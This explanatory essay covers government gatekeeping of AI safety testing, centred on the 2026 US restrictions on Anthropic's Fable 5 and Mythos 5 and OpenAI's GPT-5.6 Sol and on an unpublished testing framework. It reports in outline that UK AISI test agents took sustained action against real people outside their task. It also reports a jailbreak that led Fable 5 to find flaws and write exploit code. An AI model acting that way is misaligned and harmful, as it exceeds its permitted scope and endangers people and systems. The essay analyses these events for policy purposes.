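# Gatekeeper discretion in AI evaluation access and how to constrain it

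## What a testing gatekeeper decides, and four ways to limit its power

In a pre-release safety test, testers examine an AI model before the public can use it. They set it tasks that bear on a particular danger, such as breaking into a computer network or working out how to make a toxic chemical, and record how far it gets and whether its safeguards stop it from helping. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, agreed in 2024 to let the US government run such tests, and other large companies have followed. The findings can affect when a model goes on sale, who may buy it and how much customers trust it.

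A body whose tests have that kind of effect is a gatekeeper. It decides whether and when to test a developer's model, and what follows from the result. A developer has evaluation access if it can get a gatekeeper to test its model. Much of the public argument about testing concerns whether the tests catch real dangers. A separate problem is how to stop the gatekeeper from abusing its position, for instance by delaying one company's application while speeding up a competitor's. Regulators of exports, radio frequencies and electrical goods faced this problem decades before it arose in AI, and lawyers have a fairly settled vocabulary for it.

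### Who runs the tests in late 2026

The civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents from 2026 use the name CAISI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't see what a model can do if it refuses to answer. Specialists from other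 parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI's other duties make it a less neutral examiner than this suggests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official description, lists unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks among its duties, but also guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries.

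The security agencies hold a separate and probably stronger position. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling a conference, "We want access to all the models." Kosiba did not say which companies were taking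 part.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has usually seen new models before their release. Its access depends on the goodwill of developers and, lately, of the US government, so one gatekeeper can limit another's access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a *Politico* report that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request as standing policy for every new frontier model.

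Private evaluators include non-profits, such as METR in California, which tests models by arrangement with their developers, and companies, such as Scale AI. In October 2026 Scale, working with CAISI, published DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had run the test on roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average and mostly kept answering even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that interpreting results and making policy from them had to remain the government's job, which would leave gatekeeping to the government.

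That division may not hold everywhere. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large developers have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Under separate proposals, governments would recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit or test AI developers. Such a body would be a gatekeeper in the full sense.

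### Why a voluntary test can decide a sale

The June order does not formally require anyone in the United States to submit a model. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and then describes how much official machinery it sets up.

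Pressure to take part can come from customers. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that standards which start out voluntary may become conditions of government procurement. TechTarget similarly suggested that businesses with federal contracts might face an unofficial requirement to take part. Both were forecasts made in the weeks around the signing, and neither was based on an actual lost contract. But if four suppliers can tell a bank that a government centre has tested their models and a fifth cannot, the fifth will have to explain why, and the better the centre's reputation, the worse the fifth will look. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described NIST's team as a trusted resource for American AI developers, the kind of reputation that makes an untested model harder to sell.

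The government that invites a company to take a test also buys software, controls exports and prosecutes crimes. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not spell out the consequences of refusing to take part, so agencies can invent incentives that developers can't predict. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. A company can lawfully decline such a request, but doing so may be unwise given the government's other powers.

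The opposite worry, that voluntary tests are too weak, is also reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that gaps will open if major developers stay away or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Both worries can be justified, because a voluntary scheme has great power over a company that sells mostly to federal agencies but little over one that can safely ignore it.

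A voluntary scheme also leaves the developer without the procedures that a licensing statute would normally bring. Executive Order 14409 does not require written grounds for a refusal or provide a route to court, and section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, states that the order creates no right, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Four forms of exclusion

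Exclusion here includes more than outright refusal. A gatekeeper can exclude a developer in four ways, and each could happen to Halden, a small fictional company.

- *Refusal.* The gatekeeper will not test the model. Halden hears that the centre has no room for new developers, a week after the centre signed up a larger rival.
- *Delay.* The gatekeeper accepts the model and does not get round to it. Halden applies in March, and in September the file is still unopened.
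- *Unequal terms.* The gatekeeper tests the model on worse conditions than others get. A rival may repair its model and sit the test again, while Halden gets one attempt.
- *Hidden rules.* The gatekeeper keeps the conditions from the developer. Halden learns that its model crossed "the threshold" and may not learn what the threshold is.

Delay may do as much harm as refusal, because developers now replace their best models several times a year and a test that comes six months late covers an outdated one. Delay is also harder to contest, since there is no decision to appeal. Hidden rules make all the other problems worse, because a developer who cannot see the conditions cannot show that someone else met easier ones. For example, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided to show the details of its voluntary framework only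 to companies inside the process.

Any of the four can have an innocent explanation. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after Z.ai had released it for anyone to download, while American companies with agreements get tests before release. These different terms follow from a task that NIST has published, and a reader can agree or disagree with the reason for that task. Whether an exclusion is an abuse depends on the reason for it, and judging that requires some definitions.

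### Discretion, and Davis's three remedies

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules all permit. The best-known study of how to control it is *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, an administrative lawyer at the University of Chicago, who was thinking of police officers, prosecutors and other officials whose everyday choices rarely reach a court. Davis defines discretion a little more broadly, saying that officials have it wherever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action or inaction. Because the limits must be effective, a rule that nobody enforces doesn't reduce an official's discretion. Because inaction counts, an official who leaves Halden's file unopened has exercised discretion just as much as one who stamps it "refused".

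A gatekeeper uses its discretion arbitrarily when nothing connected with the purpose of its power explains its choice. One rough test is to swap the names on two applications and ask whether the outcomes would swap too. If they would, the names determined the outcomes, not the models. A gatekeeper can be strict, slow or wrong without being arbitrary. But if the written rules are loose enough, it can obey all of them and still decide arbitrarily, so a general instruction to act lawfully does little to prevent arbitrary decisions.

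Davis's three proposed remedies fit the four kinds of safeguards for AI testing quite well. The safeguards are published criteria, deadlines, duties for decision-makers, and appeals.

Confining discretion means limiting it with rules and removing any part that serves no purpose. Published criteria do this by setting written conditions for getting and passing a test, which every developer can read beforehand. How much they confine discretion depends on their wording. "The model must not complete more than three of the ten steps of this simulated break-in" leaves little room for favouritism, whereas "The model must be acceptably safe" confines nothing. Executive Order 14409 confines very little because it contains no public definition of "covered frontier model".

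Structuring discretion means controlling how officials choose within its limits, and Davis relied chiefly on open policies, open findings and open reasons. Deadlines also structure discretion. A review clock sets a fixed time limit for a decision, with stated rules for when the gatekeeper may pause it. It needs a default rule for when time runs out with no decision, so that the application is approved, refused or passed to a higher official. The choice of default matters more than the number of days. Refusal by default rewards a gatekeeper for doing nothing. If the default is approval, the gatekeeper can no longer block an application through inaction, so the clock confines discretion as well as structuring it, but a dangerous model may get through because officials were too busy to review it in time.

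Structuring also includes duties on deciders. One is to give a statement of reasons, a written explanation specific enough for the developer to contest. Another is recusal, which means that officials or experts step aside when they have an interest in the outcome, such as shares in a competitor. A related weakness arises when one office both writes the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA director's position for this reason and suggests that federally funded research centres serve as outside assessors, though it concedes that the extra step would take time and money.

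Checking discretion means having someone else review the decision. In an internal appeal, different people in the same institution decide the case again. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decision was lawful and reasoned.

These safeguards depend on each other. An appeal body has nothing to examine without a statement of reasons, and without published criteria a gatekeeper can give whatever reasons it finds convenient. A gatekeeper that adopts only the easiest safeguard may therefore look fair without being much fairer. Davis's scheme also has a weakness, because he hoped that agencies would mostly reform themselves. The federal judge J. Skelly Wright complained in a review that the book gave the courts too little to do. An agency can drop the limits it sets for itself, and a voluntary testing scheme whose founding order disclaims enforceable rights is badly exposed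 to that risk.

### Why testers need some room

Davis wanted to keep discretion but confine, structure and check it to the right degree, rather than as much as possible. AI testing shows why, because it has four needs that are harder to meet under tight rules.

Criteria written last year will not cover risks that emerged this year. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task, which no checklist had provided for. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs such tests. It resumed most of its work about the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This delayed any developer waiting for a test, but it is hard to call the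 delay arbitrary. A sensible time limit on the gatekeeper's decisions would allow such a pause, provided that the gatekeeper announces it and applies it to everyone in the same position.

Expert staff are scarce too. Few people can judge whether a chemistry answer would really help a poisoner, so somebody must choose which model they look at first. Published rules for ordering the queue can limit that person's discretion but can hardly remove it.

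Secrecy is the hardest of the four. Models learn from tests that circulate widely, and then score well without having the ability or the caution that the test was meant to measure. Fenkell told FedScoop that the key to DualChem was to use questions no model had seen. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but not obviously a reason to hide the subjects, the pass mark or the consequences of failing. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell every candidate what counts as a fail. The security agencies' reply is that a published threshold for cyber capabilities might reveal to an enemy what they fear and what they can already defend against. This argument has some force for the threshold, but much less for the deadline, the conflict rules or the right to a second opinion, none of which would help an attacker.

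Finally, some dangers are too urgent for the ordinary procedure. If testers find on day 29 that a model can break into hospital systems unaided, it should not be approved on day 30 just because the deadline has passed. An emergency power to hold a release solves this, but it gives the gatekeeper the widest kind of discretion. Each hold should therefore expire soon and be reviewed quickly, so that emergency holds don't replace the ordinary procedure.

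### The worry about capture

Besides favouring or punishing companies as it likes, a gatekeeper can suffer regulatory capture, in which the companies it is supposed to control shape it for their own benefit. The classic account, the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly in their favour. Established firms should prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. The limits depended partly on the state of the roads, but they were also looser where farmers owned many lorries and where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from road haulage.

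A testing gate for AI controls, or could come to control, who can enter the market. The newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) argued that compulsory tests before release could help leading companies block open-source competitors, but it offered this as an opinion and cited no example. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the three companies that commented on a draft of the administration's framework were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the government can hardly write sensible tests without the people who build the models, and an official told Axios that it was talking to many more firms than those three. Stronger evidence would be a rule that costs large companies little and small ones a lot, and adds nothing to safety.

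Capture also complicates the remedies. Detailed criteria, long written submissions and appeals all favour a company with forty lawyers over one with none, so a procedure meant to protect Halden could give its rivals another advantage. How well a safeguard works for a small developer depends a good deal on what it costs to use.

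## The US restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump's June order stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Each restriction lasted less than three weeks. They are the clearest cases so far of American officials deciding who may use a frontier model, and the officials had very little procedure to follow.

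### The letter of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model with different levels of safeguards. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which helps defenders as much as attackers. For this reason, Anthropic had shared the first Mythos in April only with invited organisations, through Project Glasswing. By early June, about 200 firms were participating, including Apple, Google and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic intended Mythos 5 for the same group. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

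On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) noted that barring foreign employees might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever was wrong.

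A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had alarmed the government. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause, an account repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow technique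 that turned up minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The published evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak made possible. It doesn't settle whether officials were right to worry about what a better jailbreak might do, which is a more reasonable worry than the one Anthropic rebutted.

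### An export control on a chatbot

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, can use such a letter to privately tell a company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

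The letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on section 744.22, a regulation aimed at military-intelligence uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. Section 744.22 concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to nearly all foreigners. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

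A more basic difficulty is that export law covers the release of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. BIS has said in the past that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving answers might count as releasing it. The *Review* replies that a patient engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet export law does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

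Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for using equipment or software that the rules already cover. But Rozenshtein observed that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

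No court has ruled on the government's legal theory, so the government can send the same letter again. On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own lawyers.

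### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's engineers were at the Commerce Department by June 15, and Tom Brown, one of its co-founders, later met Lutnick. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and to let its own foreign employees use the model. He left the ban on Fable 5 in place. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 organisations were approved, but that it was unclear which ones.

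There is some logic to clearing Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, before Fable 5. The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold when anyone could attack them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to break, and its protection comes from limiting who can use it.

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol, and restricted it to roughly 20 customers. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked for the limit. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests suggested a slightly less alarming capability. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

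OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release, but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It hoped that officials would use the meantime to build a repeatable process for later models.

Fable 5 came back online on July 1 after nearly nineteen days, the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models. To restore access, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Lutnick's letter, as 9to5Mac described it, tied the end of the licence requirement to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The letter also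 tied it to a promise to work with the government on protocols for future releases, which goes well beyond fixing one flaw in one model.

The status of Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic announced on July 1 that access was restored, but a day earlier it had said it was still working with the government to extend access to the rest of the Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. On July 9, Quartz (2026), relying on earlier reports, still described the model as open only to a narrow set of American organisations. If that is right, the limit on customers remained in place after the legal order that created it had ended.

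OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the restricted launch. CAISI had tested it, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

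### Whether the government approves releases

After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

This is probably correct as a description of OpenAI's legal position. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported, and a source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to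 limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). That answer is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary scheme.

On July 17 CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials would now decide which organisations got early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source expected a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, to handle the approvals. The sources were anonymous and the White House repeated its denial, but the report fits what OpenAI had already described in public. In August the administration completed its framework without saying who the "trusted partners" would be.

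The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The Center, a progressive think tank critical of this administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of rules. Members of Congress in both parties made much the same complaint. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, said: "No law. No process. No oversight."

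### The episode against the four safeguards

The government published no criteria for the restrictions. "Mythos-like" is a comparison with a competitor's product, and a developer can't test its own model against it. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standards the department had applied, whether it had judged every model by them, and what would lead it to lift the ban. They requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). No public reply has come to light.

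Afterwards, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find it. With such a scale in June, officials could at least have explained why Amazon's discovery justified a recall. But the scale will be applied to the companies writing it, and Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that they will shape it to their own benefit.

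The licence requirement ran "until further notice", so the ban would have continued if officials had done nothing, and in practice the default was refusal. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". OpenAI had no end date either, though Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

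Both matters moved quickly, in large part because the companies had executives who could meet with cabinet secretaries and technical staff they could send to Washington. Halden, the small developer discussed in the previous section, would have been waiting for officials to respond.

Lutnick's first letter cited statutes but gave no facts to justify the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company obtained a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, which it could dispute, but it was still guessing at the case against it. Lutnick gave little more explanation in his letter of June 26, writing that he had considered "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate.

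Kessler told the committee that the letter was based on the department's own evaluation, and that the people who assess models work in CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw and CAISI may have formed its view after the letter went out, but outsiders cannot tell without a published assessment.

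**Appeal.** Anthropic could apply for a licence through the ordinary export portal, but nobody has disclosed whether it did. Its only other remedy was to persuade Lutnick, who had signed the order. Kessler confirmed that the letter had gone through no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he maintained that the law did not require such a review for the letter. OpenAI had nothing to appeal because, by the White House's account, no one had made a decision.

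The process also did poorly on the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold it computing power, so its motives in making the report are hard to judge, but it did not make the decision. The government's position is a more serious problem. Trump had raised the idea of the United States owning stakes in leading AI companies, and on the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Altman confirmed that talks about a government stake in OpenAI were continuing. There is no evidence that this influenced anyone, but an administration that may become a shareholder in one developer while deciding when that developer and its rivals may sell has the kind of interest that recusal rules are meant to address.

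The test of swapping the names gives a mixed answer on whether the government treated Anthropic arbitrarily. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export ban. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. These facts suggest that the name mattered. But within two weeks the administration also restricted OpenAI, a company on much better terms with it, for a similar reason. Anthropic may have received an order and OpenAI a request only because OpenAI agreed to wait, while Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused. Published criteria and a written explanation would have helped outsiders judge whether the treatment was arbitrary, and would also have protected the officials if their motives were good.

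### Limits on customers

The government restricted who could use the two companies' models after testing. It did not refuse to test the models, which would have been the plainest form of exclusion, and if anything it tested them more than the companies wanted. Limits on customers can overlap with exclusion, since both companies had to meet conditions they could not read, which counts as exclusion by hidden rules. But limits on customers harm different people and need partly different protections.

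The developer loses sales but can at least argue its case in a letter or meeting. A bank or hospital left off the list loses a tool for finding its own security flaws, perhaps while a competitor has it, and has no such chance to argue. OpenAI's executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but that they could not share how the White House made its choices (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). A customer left off the list might not know whether officials had removed it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

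Companies used their own discretion in choosing early customers before the government took an interest, and Anthropic published no appeal procedure for Project Glasswing. But an organisation turned away by Anthropic could try OpenAI, whereas a government list can apply to every developer at once. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to the Republican National Committee and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has alleged that anything of the kind happened. Under the arrangements of June and July, however, the Democrats would not have been told of the decision or the reasons for it, and would have had nobody to complain to.

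## The unpublished US testing framework

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, the government had no finished procedure for reviewing a model before its release. It has had one since about the end of July. Officials have briefed a small group of large companies on the seven-page document but refused to publish it. Outsiders know about it from the executive order that called for it, anonymous accounts of its contents, and a lawsuit.

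### The order of June 2

President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 on May 21, and Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a revised version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the versions. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer's other partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also routes the role of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, through the Secretary of Commerce.

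Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (working through the NSA) and Homeland Security (working through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. In the same period, they had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines the threshold after consulting several other officials. The three departments must consult NIST, which runs the civilian testing centre, about the scheme as a whole, but the director does not have to consult it about the threshold, so NIST has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

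It is also unclear who decides whether an individual model is covered. Section 3(b) lets a developer "engage the Federal Government to determine" this, but the order does not name the official responsible. BGR reads the order as giving the NSA director the final determination, which is probably the intended meaning.

The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. In return, the government must accept suitable requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

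The 30 days only limit how long the government may have the model before the trusted partners get it. The order does not provide for an approval or a refusal on day 30. It also does not limit how long the trusted partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer could follow the order exactly and still wait months for a general release. Formally, the default is release, because nobody needs permission. But a developer that relied on this would be dealing with a government that had just shown, in June, how much it could do without the order.

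Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, applies only to "this section". It does not stop an agency from imposing a licence under another law, and Section 5(a) preserves the agencies' existing legal authority. So the letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic ten days later did not breach the order, though it may have stretched export law. A company that took Section 3(c) as a promise that it would never need a licence misread the published text.

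### What is known of the framework

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described it to Axios. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), from Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, collects these reports. According to them, a covered model is a closed-source system, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. The framework apparently defines neither standard clearly. During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

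If that is accurate, the framework differs from the order in what it tests and which models it covers. The order's secret tests measure cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's "advanced capabilities" could include biology or almost anything else. The framework also leaves out open models, while the order does not distinguish between open and closed ones. Spreading the review across several offices makes it harder for one official to act on a grudge, but also harder for a developer to find out whose objection is delaying the review.

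Leaving out open models is a strange choice on safety grounds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it, so only a check before release can work. The reason may be practical, since a voluntary scheme has little influence over open-weight developers in China. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Their developers have not read the rules and may later have to decide whether to volunteer under them.

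The August 4 meeting is the only publicly reported briefing on the finished framework. A White House official had confirmed the day before that the framework was final, without describing it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft attended. On the morning of the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Axios report that three of them had commented on a draft, unless they had seen only an early version. The framework may also not have been final, since Forlini (2026) described the companies as reviewing "the current draft".

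Officials told the companies at the meeting that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, Semafor reported. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons.

### Who was left out

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of these conversations. This evidence concerns briefings. No small developer is known to have requested a test under the framework and been turned away, so the exclusion comes from hidden rules rather than refusals.

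For a small closed developer, though, hidden rules may have much the same effect. Suppose Halden, the fictional company from earlier, has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws. To volunteer, it would have to hand over its most valuable product for up to a month, and perhaps lock out its own engineers, on terms it has never seen. If it stays away, a customer may wonder why. Google can question officials in person, but Halden does not know which questions to ask. In August, Semafor reported similar fears in the industry that companies without a briefing would not opt in because they knew too little.

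Few small companies build models anywhere near the frontier, so officials with 60 days to finish the job had an innocent reason to start with those that do. But a small company cannot tell whether it is near a secret threshold, and sending it the same seven pages would have taken almost no effort.

### The coalition letter

On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release. The signatories were an unusually wide mix, with Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, both on the right, joining Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework but argued that it still had to disclose the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational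 details". The signatories also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, disadvantage smaller and open-source labs and lead to regulatory capture.

The warning about the market is a forecast, and none of the signatories is a company that says it lost business, but the forecast is reasonable for the same reasons that apply to Halden. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had been blunter in August, telling Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The White House did not publish the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional Democrats were still asking to see it in October.

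### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, its science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the legal authority for the scheme and information about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses or stalls, though the agency can withhold records that the Act exempts.

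The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the export bureau missed the legal ten-day deadline for answering the request for faster handling. On September 1 the group sued in Washington and asked the judge to order the records produced by the end of the month.

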